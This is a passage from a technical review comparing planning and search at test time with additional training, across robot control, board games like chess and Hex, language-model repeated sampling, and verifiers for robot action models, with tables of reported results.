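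They first tested planning alone, with a known reward function and no terminal value function. They varied the horizon from 5 to 30 steps and the sample count from 50 to 2,000, and the largest value of each gave the best results. They drew candidates either from Gaussian noise or from a *proposal*, a network that had learned the typical movements of a successful agent but received no information about the task. The table gives returns with CEM.

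| Controller | Ant, forward | OP3, forward | OP3, backward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian candidates, exact simulator | 780 | 13 | 11 |
| Proposal alone, no search | 615 | 277 | 318 |
| Proposal with search, learned model | 1,222 | 338 | 462 |
| Near-optimal agent | 1,580 | 480 | 570 |

On the OP3 robot, the largest search over Gaussian candidates achieved almost no return, even with a perfect model. A proposal that was not given the walking direction achieved more than 20 times as much without any search. Adding search with the learned model improved on this, but search with the same proposal and the exact simulator lowered the forward-walking return to 187, below that of the proposal alone. Byravan and colleagues suggest that OP3 is hard to plan for partly because an episode ends when the robot falls.

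They then trained a task-specific policy alongside the planner. Their main planner was *sequential Monte Carlo*, which advances all candidates together and, after each step, drops some of the poor ones and duplicates good ones. It draws each new action from the policy at the predicted state, whereas their CEM uses the policy only for the starting plan.

With this policy, 250 samples and a horizon of 10 were enough, or 2,500 model calls per plan, whereas the best planning-only setting needed at least 60,000. On the OP3 pose task, more samples made no significant difference, and a 20-step horizon helped only slightly while slowing the experiments considerably. Planning at every step did slightly worse than planning at a random half of the steps and following the policy at the others. These comparisons cover one task and two random seeds, so they are suggestive at best, but they fit the earlier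 coverage argument for sampling from a policy.

Byravan and colleagues found that the policy could also replace the planner, depending on how it was trained. When they trained it with a model-free algorithm on data the planner had collected, the planner performed better than the model-free baseline, but the policy by itself did not. When they added a loss that made the policy imitate the executed actions, it matched the planner without any search. On the simpler walking tasks, a well-tuned model-free agent eventually did about as well as any version with a planner.

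Byravan and colleagues found only partial support for a common argument for planning, that a dynamics model carries over to new tasks while a policy does not. Policies did transfer badly, since a proposal trained on forward walking slowed learning on the pose task. However, reusing a trained dynamics model also brought little improvement, even when the new task was identical to the old one, because the planner still lacked good candidates.

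### Planning only in unfamiliar states

A robot can also keep its planner and use it less often. Goh, Yang and Luan (2026), in *Think Fast, Plan Selectively*, built Fast-TD-MPC on this idea, with three parts that are all fixed before the robot runs:

- A small network trained to imitate the actions of TD-MPC2's planner.
- TD-MPC2's planner, unchanged.
- A gate that measures how unusual the current latent state is and calls the planner if the measurement exceeds a threshold.

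The gate computes the squared *Mahalanobis distance*,

$$g(z) \;=\; (z-\bar z)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(z-\bar z),$$

where z is the current latent state, and z̄ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the latent states that the imitation network visited in earlier runs. A deviation counts for more in a direction where those states varied little. The threshold is a percentile of the scores on held-out states, and a higher percentile means less planning.

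One call to the planner takes about 26 ms on an Nvidia H100, and one to the network 0.4 ms. The encoder, the gate and the simulator add about 1.9 ms per step. If the controller plans on a share ρ of the steps, the average time per step is about 1.9 + 26.2ρ + 0.4(1 − ρ) ms. For ρ = 0.4 this gives 12.6 ms, close to the 12.2 ms that Goh and colleagues measured on the Control Suite with the 75th-percentile threshold.

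They ran three seeds on each of 103 tasks: 39 from the Control Suite, 50 tabletop tasks from Meta-World, 10 tasks for a simulated human hand from MyoSuite, and 4 object-handling tasks from ManiSkill2. The table gives the average return for the Control Suite and the average success rate in percent for the others, with milliseconds per step in brackets.

| Controller | Control Suite | Meta-World | MyoSuite | ManiSkill2 |
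|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning every step, 512 samples | 820 (27.3) | 84 (26.9) | 40 (35.5) | 65 (45.9) |
| Planning every step, 64 samples | 639 (26.9) | 85 (26.7) | 24 (35.4) | 63 (41.5) |
| TD-MPC2's own policy | 560 (1.9) | 82 (2.7) | 18 (3.8) | 48 (11.1) |
| Imitation network | 623 (1.6) | 87 (2.5) | 35 (3.6) | 19 (10.7) |
| Planning every other step | 813 (14.4) | 86 (14.7) | 45 (19.3) | 60 (28.4) |
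| Gate, 75th percentile | 823 (12.2) | 85 (18.7) | 37 (26.6) | 47 (23.3) |
| Gate, 90th percentile | 785 (6.5) | 85 (12.2) | 37 (22.6) | 32 (16.0) |

Cutting the samples from 512 to 64 removes seven-eighths of the model calls, but on the Control Suite it saves only 0.4 ms and lowers the return by 22%. Planning on alternate steps removes half the model calls, saves 13 ms and lowers the return by less than 1%. On hardware like this, an engineer who needs a faster controller should therefore try planning less often before reducing the number of samples. The loss at 64 samples may overstate the importance of the number of samples, because TD-MPC2 normally keeps its best 64 candidates, and a 64-sample planner with that setting would discard none.

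On Meta-World, search has no measurable benefit. Every controller scores between 82% and 87%, and the imitation network takes a tenth of the time. On ManiSkill2, the imitation network succeeds in 19% of episodes and the full planner in 65%, but these averages are imprecise because they cover only four tasks, and their confidence intervals extend more than 35 points either way.

The Control Suite average hides large differences between tasks. On Quadruped Run, the planner and the imitation network both score 950. The planner outscores the network 823 to 171 on Dog Run, 606 to 40 on Humanoid Walk, and 941 to 100 on Walker Run Backwards. The walker has 6 action dimensions, compared with 38 for the dog, so a large action space is not the only reason a task needs search.

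The gate is most useful when a minority of states need planning. On the Control Suite, the 90th-percentile gate scored 785 at 6.5 ms, while planning on every fifth step scored 743 at 6.6 ms. On MyoSuite, the fixed schedule was better. Planning on every tenth step took 6.6 ms and matched the full planner's score of 40%, while the 90th-percentile gate called the planner on 60% of steps and scored 37%.

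The gate can waste time like this because it triggers planning in unfamiliar states, where search does not always help. On Quadruped Walk, the imitation network scored slightly above the planner, yet the 90th-percentile gate still spent 18 ms per step, mostly on planning. Goh and colleagues tried a second version that counts a state as familiar only if the network earned at least as much reward there as the planner typically did at the same point in an episode. This version matched the first with less planning on Meta-World and MyoSuite, but on the Control Suite it needed 10.8 ms to reach the score of 784 that the first reached in 6.5 ms.

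### Disturbances, and the slowest step

An imitation network learns from the states its teacher visits, so an unexpected push can take it to a state it wasn't trained on. Goh and colleagues tested this by applying five disturbances together: noisy observations, noisy actions, sudden changes of velocity, altered gravity and random forces. On the Control Suite, the disturbances cut the planner's return by 25%, from 820 to 616, and the imitation network's by 35%, from 623 to 405.

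Under disturbance, the 90th-percentile gate planned on 45% of steps instead of 18%. Its return fell from 785 to 586, and its time per step rose from 6.5 to 13.6 ms. Planning on alternate steps did about as well, with a return of 577 at 14.5 ms per step, but it takes that long without a disturbance too. The gate's advantage is that it uses less compute in ordinary conditions.

On Meta-World, the disturbances cut every controller's success to about 50%, and the extra planning barely helped. The same gate called the planner on 82% of steps, up from 39%, and succeeded 49% of the time at 22.8 ms, while the imitation network alone succeeded 47% of the time at 2.6 ms.

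The average time per step is also the wrong measure for a robot with a fixed control cycle, because a gated controller still takes about 26 ms on the steps where it plans. That is too long for a 10 ms cycle, and the controller plans after a push, when a late action does the most harm. Goh and colleagues tested only in simulation, and they note that the gate reacts only after the robot enters an unfamiliar state.

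### Measuring the exchange rate

These results show that training can replace search, but not how much training compute replaces a given amount of planning compute. To measure that, researchers would have to train several models with different amounts of compute, run each with several planning budgets, and find the combinations that give the same return, as they have done for the board game Hex.

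None of the continuous-control studies described so far fits such a law. Hansen, Su and Wang found that multitask TD-MPC2 agents improved as their networks grew, up to 317 million parameters, but this result does not show how much search a larger model replaces. TD-MPC's ablation varied the planning budget for a single trained agent per task. Nguyen and colleagues varied both the network's training and the planner's budget, but they used only one world model per task, so their data cannot show whether more search makes up for a weaker model.

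Their data allow a rough comparison on Push-T. They retrained GC-IDM on fractions of the recordings for 50 passes each, so training steps grew in proportion to the data. Fu and Ning's sweep of CEM sample counts used the same kind of model, the same goal distance and the same 30 iterations.

| Share of recordings used to train GC-IDM | GC-IDM success (%) | CEM samples with similar success | CEM success (%) |
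|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 58.5 | 8 | 56 |
| 25% | 76.5 | 16 | 74 |
| 100% | 85.0 | 32 | 83 |

In this range, doubling the number of samples helped about as much as increasing training four- or fivefold. This estimate combines two studies with separately trained world models, and the GC-IDM figures come from a single seed. More recordings also bring more varied examples, so the gain does not come from compute alone. Increasing the network's depth from one layer to five also raised success from 70.5% to 87.5%, while making it eight times wider changed little.

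On the other tasks, there is no exchange rate between training and search compute, at least within the budgets tested. GC-IDM trained on 1% of the TwoRooms recordings succeeded in 87% of episodes, about the same as the best of the 12 CEM settings. With 5% of the Reacher recordings it reached 99.5%, while CEM levelled off at 76%. Any formula for trading training against search would therefore need a ceiling for each task, beyond which more search cannot substitute for more training. That ceiling would depend on the model, the score and how often the controller observes.

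## Search in board games and Atari, and its exchange rate with training

One researcher has run an experiment with the board game Hex that is still missing for robots. Game programs grow a tree of possible moves one position at a time, whereas the planners described so far sample whole action sequences.

### How tree search chooses a move

The usual method is *Monte Carlo tree search* (MCTS). AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, combines it with a network that has two outputs. The *policy* gives each move a probability, and the *value* estimates the result of the game from a given position. Each node of the tree is a position and each branch is a move. One *simulation* adds one node:

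1. **Select.** Start at the current position and follow the most promising branch at each node until the path leaves the tree.
2. **Expand.** Add the new position to the tree and run the network on it once to get its policy and value.
3. **Back up.** Use the new value to update the average value and the visit count of every branch on the path. In a two-player game, the value changes sides at each level.

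After a fixed number of simulations, the program chooses a move according to how often it visited each one. The most promising branch in step 1 is the move a with the highest

$$Q(s,a) \;+\; c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+N(s,a)}.$$

Q is the move's average value so far, P is the probability the policy gives it, N(s) and N(s,a) count visits to the position and to the move, and c is a constant. Suppose values run from 0 to 1, c = 1.25 and the position has had 100 visits. Move A has probability 0.6, an average value of 0.40 and 80 visits, so it scores 0.49. Move B has probability 0.1, an average value of 0.45 and 10 visits, so it scores 0.56 and gets the next simulation. If the opponent has a strong reply to B, B's average falls as the search finds it, and the search goes back to A.

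AlphaZero needs the rules of the game to work out the position after each move. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, which plans with a learned model instead. One network encodes the board or screen as a hidden state, a dynamics network predicts the next hidden state and the reward for any move, and a third network predicts the policy and value from the hidden state. The team trained all three together, over five-step sequences, to predict only rewards, values and policies.

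The tree stores every state it has reached, so each simulation calls the dynamics network at most once, however deep the path is. MuZero's 800 simulations per move in board games therefore need at most 800 calls, compared with 9,216 for one TD-MPC2 plan. However, the calls are hard to run in parallel because each simulation depends on the results of earlier ones. A program can run several simulations at once by temporarily lowering the scores of paths that are still waiting for a result, but Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, notes that this can reduce the quality of the search. After each move, Braun's program keeps the still-relevant part of the tree, which is the tree-search version of a warm start.

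### Thinking time in Go, chess and Atari

Researchers measure playing strength in *Elo* points. A 100-point lead gives an expected score of 64% against the weaker player, and a 400-point lead gives 91%.

Schrittwieser and colleagues trained AlphaZero and MuZero to play Go with 800 simulations per move, which takes about 0.1 seconds, then tested them with up to 10 seconds per move. Both kept getting stronger with more time, and MuZero matched AlphaZero throughout, although MuZero searched with a learned model and AlphaZero used the exact rules. A learned model can therefore support a search about 100 times longer than the one it was trained with.

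Braun measured a longer curve in chess. The program has 6.3 million parameters and trained for 2.5 days on eight GPUs. At every search budget, it played 100 games against each of two versions of Stockfish 13. The table uses the closer match at each budget.

| Searches per move | Elo | Gain over the row above | Expected score against the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (policy only) | 1,658 | – | – |
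| 100 | 2,456 | 798 | 99% |
| 1,000 | 2,925 | 469 | 94% |
| 10,000 | 3,114 | 189 | 75% |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 137 | 69% |

Returns diminish here too, but much later than in control. Fu and Ning's planners mostly levelled off by 32 to 64 samples, whereas the chess program still gained 137 rating points from its last tenfold increase in search. Each rating is uncertain by about 50 points either way. At the two largest budgets, the program ran 4 and 16 simulations at a time, which may have weakened its play.

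Search helps much less in Atari than in Go. Schrittwieser and colleagues trained MuZero on 57 Atari games with 50 simulations per search and then varied the number. The average score rose slightly up to about 100 simulations, levelled off, and dipped slightly with much longer searches. MuZero also played well with a single simulation, which amounts to following the policy network. They suggest that by the end of training the policy had already learned most of what search would add, and that the learned model is probably less accurate in Atari than in Go.

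### The exchange rate in Hex

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how training compute and search trade off in the game Hex. Two players take turns placing stones on a board of hexagonal cells, and each tries to connect two opposite sides. The board can be any size, so Jones could make the game harder in small steps. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero models on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, saved snapshots during training, and tested them with search trees of 1 to 512 nodes.

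Performance rose with training compute along a similar curve on every board. Models started at the level of random play, gained about 500 Elo for each tenfold increase in compute, and stopped improving at perfect play. Each extra cell of board width multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by about seven. Results on small boards therefore predicted results on larger ones.

For a single snapshot, Elo rose with the size of the test-time tree along a sigmoid, changing little for the smallest trees, climbing steeply in the middle of the range and then levelling off. Jones then compared combinations of training and test-time compute that gave the same Elo. For every 10 times more training compute, a model needed about 15 times less test-time compute, down to a minimum of one node, which means no search.

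Ten times more search replaces about 7 times more training, and doubling the search replaces about 1.8 times more. On Push-T, doubling the CEM samples was roughly estimated to replace four or five times more training, but that estimate covers only 8 to 32 samples, where performance still rises steeply. It therefore does not show that search replaces more training in control than in games.

### What the Hex slope implies for total compute

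Jones's slope also determines how a developer should divide compute between training a model and using it. The following is a calculation from that slope and holds only where the slope does. Let T be the training compute, t the compute per move, and M the number of moves the model will make over its lifetime. Since log₁₀ 15 ≈ 1.18, models of equal strength satisfy t = kT^(−1.18) for some constant k. The total compute is

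$$C(T) \;=\; T + M\,k\,T^{-1.18}.$$

More training raises the first term and lowers the second. The total is lowest where the derivative is zero:

$$1 \;=\; 1.18\,M\,k\,T^{-2.18} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad T^{*} \;=\; (1.18\,k\,M)^{1/2.18} \;\propto\; M^{0.46}.$$

For a fixed playing strength, the amount of search per move that minimizes total compute falls as M^(−0.54), where M is the number of moves the model has to make. If M is 100 times larger, total compute is lowest with about 8 times more training and 12 times less search per move.

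In the example below, a developer has found the best split of compute for the original number of moves, with 1 unit for training and 0.85 units for all the moves combined. The developer then needs 100 times as many moves at the same strength.

| Training compute | Reduction in search per move | Compute for all moves | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 85 | 86 |
| 3 | 3.6-fold | 23.4 | 26.4 |
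| 8.3 | 12-fold | 7.1 | 15.4 |
| 30 | 55-fold | 1.6 | 31.6 |
| 100 | 225-fold | 0.4 | 100.4 |

Keeping the old model uses more than five times as much compute as the best option. The exact amount of training matters less, since training twice or half as much as the best amount adds about 30% to the total.

The calculation does not hold when the tree has shrunk to one node, when the model approaches perfect play, or when the search budget is on a flat part of the sigmoid. It also counts only compute. Training has a further advantage for a robot with a deadline, because less search also means less delay. M is large for a robot, because a controller that plans 20 times per second makes 72,000 decisions an hour. However, the exponent of 0.46 is a result for Hex, not control.

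### Estimates beyond Hex

In *Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference*, a report for the research group Epoch AI, Villalobos and Atkinson (2023) compared tree search with other ways of trading training compute against test-time compute. They measured the *span* of each trade-off, the range over which one kind of compute replaces the other at a rate better than six to one. They put the maximum span for tree search at 1.6 orders of magnitude, or about 40-fold, in both training and test-time compute. The span shrinks suddenly towards zero as a model approaches perfect play.

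On the Hex slope, the best search budget stays within that span when the number of moves rises 100-fold. A rise of about 900-fold would reduce the best budget 40-fold, which is the whole span. Epoch AI's *Train Once, Deploy Many* likewise states that such trade-offs work only within a limited range, often a few orders of magnitude.

Villalobos and Atkinson offer a rule of thumb across all the techniques they studied: a developer can cut either training or test-time compute to about a tenth by increasing the other somewhat more than 10 times. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* applies this to a company's total compute. If a company uses 1 unit for training and 100 for running its model, it can instead use 10 units for each. Performance stays the same, and the total falls from 101 units to 20.

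Epoch AI also proves a general rule. If β orders of magnitude of training compute replace α orders of magnitude of test-time compute, the split that minimizes total compute puts a share α/(α + β) into training. The Hex slope gives α = 1.18 and β = 1, so training gets 54% of the total, however many moves the model makes. For training compute to exceed test-time compute tenfold, or the reverse, the ratio of α to β would have to be above 10 or below 0.1, and Epoch AI sees no evidence for ratios that extreme. The rule assumes that developers know the demand for a model before they train it, and that the known trade-offs have not reached their limits.

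Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* interprets the results of Jones and of Villalobos and Atkinson to mean that 10 times more test-time compute is often worth 0.5 to 1 order of magnitude more training compute. Jones's slope alone gives 0.85 orders of magnitude. A newer comparison of language models, in MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, points to a similar rate. On a test of hard science questions, a model with a tenth of the training compute needed 1.6 million output tokens to match the larger model's score, about 14 times as many as the 111,000 or so the larger model used.

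Braun tested a related exchange in chess, using smaller networks instead of shorter training. One network had 474,000 parameters and learned from the search results of a teacher 13 times its size. With 64 searches each, the small network trailed the teacher by 291 Elo points. It needed 850 searches to match the teacher's 64, which takes about the same amount of network arithmetic. But in the time the teacher took for 64 searches, the small network ran only 186 and still trailed by 166 points. A small network doesn't use a GPU as efficiently, and the work of managing the tree doesn't shrink with the network. An exchange rate measured in arithmetic can therefore overstate what a program gains under a time limit.

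Another of Braun's small networks trailed its teacher by 176 Elo points with 25 searches each and by 258 with 250 each. The gap grew because the teacher gained more from the extra search. It would have stayed constant if both networks' Elo had risen at the same rate with the logarithm of search. Braun cautions that this teacher was poor at converting winning positions, so the exact gaps may not apply to other networks, but the increase is a reason not to use one fixed exchange rate at every search budget.

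### Search during training and search at test time

Programs like MuZero use search to produce training targets for the policy, to choose moves in the games that supply the training data, and to choose moves when the finished program plays. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (Hamrick, Friesen et al., 2020) separated these uses by switching off parts of the search.

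They used eight tasks: the Atari games Ms. Pacman and Hero, a simplified version of Pacman, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, Go on a 9×9 board, and three Control Suite tasks with discretized actions. Their agents used 10 to 150 simulations per search, depending on the task. They ran ten seeds per task and scaled the scores so that an untrained policy gets 0 and full MuZero gets 100.

| Where the agent uses full search | Median score |
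|---|---|
| Nowhere (training targets look one step ahead) | 46.7 |
| Training targets only | 68.5 |
| Collecting training data only | 66.7 |
| Training targets and data collection | 90.3 |
| Training targets, data collection and test time | 100 |

Search during training accounts for about 44 of the 53 points between the first and last rows, and search at test time for about 10. The median does not show the differences between tasks. Test-time search was crucial in Go and in Acrobot, where the task is to swing up a two-link pendulum.

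The team then gave the trained agents more search than they had used in training, on every task except Go. The agents scored 7.4 points higher with the usual amount of search than with none, but with 625 simulations they scored 4.7 points below their usual level. With more simulations, scores rose slightly on Acrobot and Sokoban and fell on the simplified Pacman.

Hamrick and colleagues also replaced the learned model with the real simulator, a test of Schrittwieser and colleagues' suggestion that model errors limit search in Atari. Searching with 25 to 625 simulations raised the median score by only about 2 points over the baseline. Ms. Pacman's score more than doubled, but the simulator gave the agent information that a player cannot see, such as when the ghosts will stop being edible. Model errors therefore seem to explain only a small part of the plateau on these tasks.

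A poor value function can do more harm. When the team replaced tree search with breadth-first search, which tries every move regardless of its probability, performance collapsed even with the real simulator. They suggest that the value function is least accurate for moves the policy rarely chooses. Chang and colleagues traced the failure of search in MR.Q to a similar mismatch.

Extra search also failed to make up for not having trained on a problem. Hamrick and colleagues trained agents on 5, 10 or 100 Pacman mazes and tested them on mazes they had not seen. With the learned model, scores rose slightly up to 125 simulations and then dropped sharply. With the real simulator, they rose for longer and began to fall at 3,125 simulations. Even the best score was far below what an agent could reach by training directly on the new mazes.

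The search used in training can be small. Schrittwieser and colleagues found that MuZero learned a good policy for Ms. Pacman with only 6 simulations per move, fewer than the game's 8 actions, although more simulations helped it learn faster. Hamrick and colleagues found that looking two moves ahead was enough for reasonable results even in Go.

Ota, Osa and colleagues (2026) removed search from training altogether in *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent, KLENT, learns the value of each move directly. Each update raises the probability of high-value moves, but limits how far the policy can shift and keeps it somewhat random. Averaged over five board games, KLENT needed 75 million simulator steps to win half its games against a fixed opponent without search. The most efficient search-based method, Gumbel AlphaZero, needed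 300 million.

Every agent then searched at test time, with both sides using 800 simulations per move. Each agent had trained on 800 million simulator steps. The table gives win rates against a common opponent.

| Game | Average number of legal moves | AlphaZero (%) | Gumbel AlphaZero (%) | KLENT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal Shogi | 7.5 | 31 | 67 | 63 |
| Othello | 8.0 | 51 | 47 | 55 |
| Gardner Chess | 9.5 | 64 | 70 | 81 |
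| 9×9 Go | 42.3 | 7 | 37 | 89 |
| Hex | 90.6 | 8 | 47 | 98 |

KLENT's lead is largest in the two games with the most legal moves, where search during training needs the most simulations to be useful. A network trained without search can therefore guide search well at test time.

This seems to conflict with Hamrick and colleagues' finding that search helps mainly during training, but the two studies count compute differently. Hamrick and colleagues compared agents after the same number of learning steps, without counting the simulations used for search. Ota and colleagues counted every simulator step, including those inside the search. Search during training improves what an agent learns from each step, but the agent may learn more if the same compute is used to play additional games. Ota and colleagues note that their result concerns efficiency, and that search-based training could still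 perform better with a very large budget.

### Why games favour search

The rules of a board game are an exact model, so AlphaZero can predict the position after 30 moves as reliably as after one. When a search path reaches the end of the game, the rules also give the true result instead of an estimate. MuZero's Go results show that a learned model can be good enough, but Go is deterministic and both players see the whole board, while a robot has to predict friction and contact from incomplete measurements.

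A game also offers a limited number of moves, so the search can visit the same move hundreds of times and average the results. A continuous planner almost never draws the same action twice, so it has to learn about a region of actions from scattered samples. The number of possible sequences in a game still grows exponentially with depth, but the policy directs most simulations to a few plausible moves.

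The position in a board game also stays the same while the program searches. Braun's chess program runs 100,000 searches in just under five seconds. At that speed, a robot with a 50 ms control cycle would have time for about 1,000 searches, and the chess program rates 326 points lower with that many than with 100,000.

These conditions alone are not enough. Atari games have at most 18 actions and pause while the program thinks, yet MuZero gains little there from longer search, and its policy network plays almost as well alone. Search adds much more in chess, where Braun's policy network is almost 1,600 points weaker without it. Of the three control tasks Hamrick and colleagues tried, only Acrobot benefits strongly from test-time search. How much search helps therefore depends on both the kind of task and what the policy has failed to learn.

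## Test-time compute in language models and in robot policies that sample and check

Developers of language models, like developers of game programs, must choose how much compute to use for each answer after training. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It can use more compute on a question in three main ways.

A language model can use extra test-time compute to reason for longer, by writing out intermediate steps or revising a first draft. Each token depends on the ones before it, so this work runs in sequence, like a planner's refinement iterations. In *repeated sampling*, the model answers the same question many times with some randomness. These attempts are independent and can run in parallel, like a planner's N candidates. A *verifier* is a second model or program that scores answers. In guided search, it also scores partial answers, and the language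 model continues from the most promising ones.

In 2024, Snell, Lee and colleagues found that the best way to use test-time compute depends heavily on how hard the question is, and that a small model with more test-time compute can outperform a larger one. They took the trained models as given, so they did not address how to train a model that will answer each question many times.

### Repeated sampling and unequal difficulty

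If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds has the same form as for random search in the N-chain:

$$\text{pass@}k \;=\; 1-(1-p)^k.$$

For p = 0.1, the formula gives 65% with ten attempts and almost 100% with a hundred. But a benchmark contains both easy and hard problems, and its score is the average of the formula over all of them. The model solves the easy problems within a few attempts, so only the hard ones are left and each further attempt adds less to the score.

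Researchers often model how difficulty varies across problems with a Beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1 and has two parameters, a and b. The share of problems still unsolved after k attempts then falls roughly as k^(−a) instead of exponentially. The table compares two invented benchmarks with the same average success rate of 10% per attempt. The second has a = 0.2 and b = 1.8, so most of its problems are very hard.

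| Attempts (k) | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All problems equally hard: solved (%) | 10 | 65 | 100 | 100 |
| Unequal difficulty: solved (%) | 10 | 34 | 57 | 73 |

Pass@k counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts is right, so a system can match that rate in practice only if something can recognise the right answer. A test suite can often do this for code, and a proof checker can do it for formal mathematics. Most other tasks need a learned verifier, which makes mistakes.

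### Training a model for repeated sampling

The usual rule for training a language model, from a 2022 study of the Chinchilla model, is about 20 training tokens per parameter. This rule doesn't count the compute used to run the model afterwards. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) includes it. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, and generating one token in each of k attempts at a question takes about 2Nk.

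They set separate limits on the two amounts of compute, 6ND and 2Nk. Adding the two together would make sense only if 2Nk were multiplied by the number of tokens the model will generate in its lifetime. If 2Nk is limited to C, k can be at most C/(2N), so a model half the size gets twice as many attempts.

The main experiment allowed 2 billion operations per token position and 2.56 × 10¹⁹ operations for training. Within these limits, a 37-million-parameter model gets 27 attempts and about 115 billion training tokens, or about 3,100 per parameter. A 455-million-parameter model gets two attempts and 9.4 billion training tokens, or about 21 per parameter.

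The team fitted two formulas to 106 models with 5 million to 901 million parameters. The first is the Chinchilla formula for a model's prediction error plus a term that shrinks as k grows. The second predicts pass@k directly, using a Beta distribution for difficulty. Under both formulas, the optimal models were much smaller and trained on far more tokens per parameter than under the Chinchilla rule. When fitted only to the 85 conventionally trained models, the formulas predicted the results of the 21 longer-trained ones with average errors of 2.8% and 8.4%, and both were somewhat too optimistic.

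The best longer-trained model beat the best conventional model on all eight tasks. The table shows pass@k in percent for four of them, with model size in millions of parameters in brackets.

| Task | Best longer-trained model | Best conventional model |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the last word of a passage | 49.9 (37) | 27.3 (455) |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 57.9 (37) | 18.4 (901) |
| Recall of simple facts | 14.6 (84) | 5.8 (901) |
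| Easy school science questions | 0.14 (149) | 0.07 (611) |

The advantage remained after further training on specific tasks, although the recommended number of tokens per parameter fell somewhat. All the models are tiny by current standards, and their scores on some tasks are close to zero, so the forecasts for large models are extrapolations. The small model also gets full credit if one of its 27 answers is right, which is fair only if the verifier can find that answer.

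Unlike Jones in the Hex experiment, Roberts and colleagues hold both budgets fixed and ask how large the model should be.

### Predicting the best score

Li, Qian and Mou (2026), in *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search*, found that the highest scores a learned verifier gave to repeated answers closely followed the upper end of a bell curve, even when the rest of the distribution was irregular. The best-of-N argument for planners therefore also gives the expected best score among N answers, with μ and σ as the mean and standard deviation of the fitted curve.

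The program uses this result to decide where to search. It writes several partial answers, completes each one a few times, and estimates μ and σ from the best scores. It then uses the rest of the budget on the partial answer with the highest predicted maximum.

Suppose the scores of completions are normally distributed, with mean 1 and standard deviation 1 for partial answer A, and mean 0 and standard deviation 1.5 for B. With ten completions, the best score should be about 2.5 from A and 2.3 from B. With 1,000, it should be about 4.2 from A and 4.9 from B. The better choice therefore depends on how many completions the remaining budget allows. Li and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, ordinary best-of-N sampling would need a polynomially larger budget to reach the same expected score as their method.

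That score comes from the verifier, so a higher score does not guarantee a better answer. If some of σ comes from the verifier's errors, the search also favours partial answers whose scores are unreliable. In a robot simulator, researchers can test directly whether higher-scoring candidates do better, by running every candidate from the same starting state and seeing which ones succeed.

### Robot policies with a verifier

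A *vision-language-action model* (VLA) is a network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot actions, usually in short blocks called *chunks*. Most VLAs learn by imitating recorded demonstrations. A VLA can produce different actions from the same input, so a robot can sample several and use a verifier to select one. Many verifiers score the actions directly, without simulating their consequences.

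*RoboMonkey* (Kwok, Agia and colleagues, 2025) first measured how much a perfect verifier could reduce action error. For each of 1,000 recorded situations, it sampled up to 10,000 actions and kept the one with the smallest error relative to the demonstrator's action. For OpenVLA, a VLA with about 7 billion parameters, the error fell by 59%, roughly following a power law in the number of samples. If that law held from the first sample onwards, each tenfold increase in samples would cut the error by about 20%.

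A deployed robot has no demonstration to compare its actions with, so the team trained a 7-billion-parameter verifier on 20 million pairs of actions to pick the one closer to the demonstration. Using it to choose among 64 candidates cut OpenVLA's error by 21%. An earlier verifier, V-GPS, cut the error by 6%, and its choices got worse beyond eight candidates because the search selected actions that its value function wrongly scored highly.

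The smaller action errors came with more successful episodes:

- On four simulated tasks, RoboMonkey succeeded in 47.5% of episodes, nine points more than OpenVLA alone. This figure takes the best of six sampling settings for each task, so it is probably a little high.
- On ten longer simulated tasks from the LIBERO-Long benchmark, success rose from 49.8% to 56.5%.
- On a physical arm with four unfamiliar tasks, it rose from 35% to 60%, or from 14 successes to 24 in 40 trials.

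*DiVeR* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured success at several sample counts. Its verifier is a two-layer network that reads the VLA's internal representation of each candidate and is trained on whether whole episodes succeeded. At most moments, such as when the arm moves through empty space, the candidates are nearly identical and the choice hardly matters, so training gives more weight to moments when they differ. A moment when the candidates' spread is one standard deviation above the episode's average gets about 1.65 times the weight of an average moment.

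The table gives success rates on LIBERO-Long for two VLAs, π₀ and its successor π₀.₅. KDPE uses no verifier and picks the candidate most similar to the others.

| Candidates (N) | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π₀ with DiVeR | 83.5 | 84.0 | 86.3 | 87.5 | 89.3 |
| π₀ with KDPE | 83.5 | 83.5 | 84.5 | 82.8 | 82.3 |
| π₀.₅ with DiVeR | 93.5 | 94.8 | 96.0 | 97.0 | 97.5 |

Extra candidates helped only when there was a way to rank them. On 18 simulated kitchen tasks, π₀.₅ succeeded in 43.1% of episodes with one candidate, 44.1% with one picked at random from 16, and 54.7% with DiVeR. On a physical arm, DiVeR raised success from 58.3% to 71.9% over 96 episodes.

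### The cost of drawing and checking candidates

RoboMonkey takes about 650 ms to draw and check 16 candidate actions on an Nvidia H100, which allows 1.5 decisions per second. Its vision-language-action model (VLA) generates only a handful of actions. RoboMonkey then fits a Gaussian to them and samples the 16 candidates from it, which takes almost no time. Scoring the candidates takes about 350 ms.

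DiVeR's small network needs less than 0.5 ms to score a candidate, so nearly all the delay comes from the VLA. Generating 16 candidates takes about 205 ms with π₀.₅ and 360 ms with π₀ on an older GPU. RoboMeter, a much larger verifier that scores images of each candidate's outcome, took 743 ms on the kitchen tasks and had a 50.1% success rate, lower than DiVeR's.

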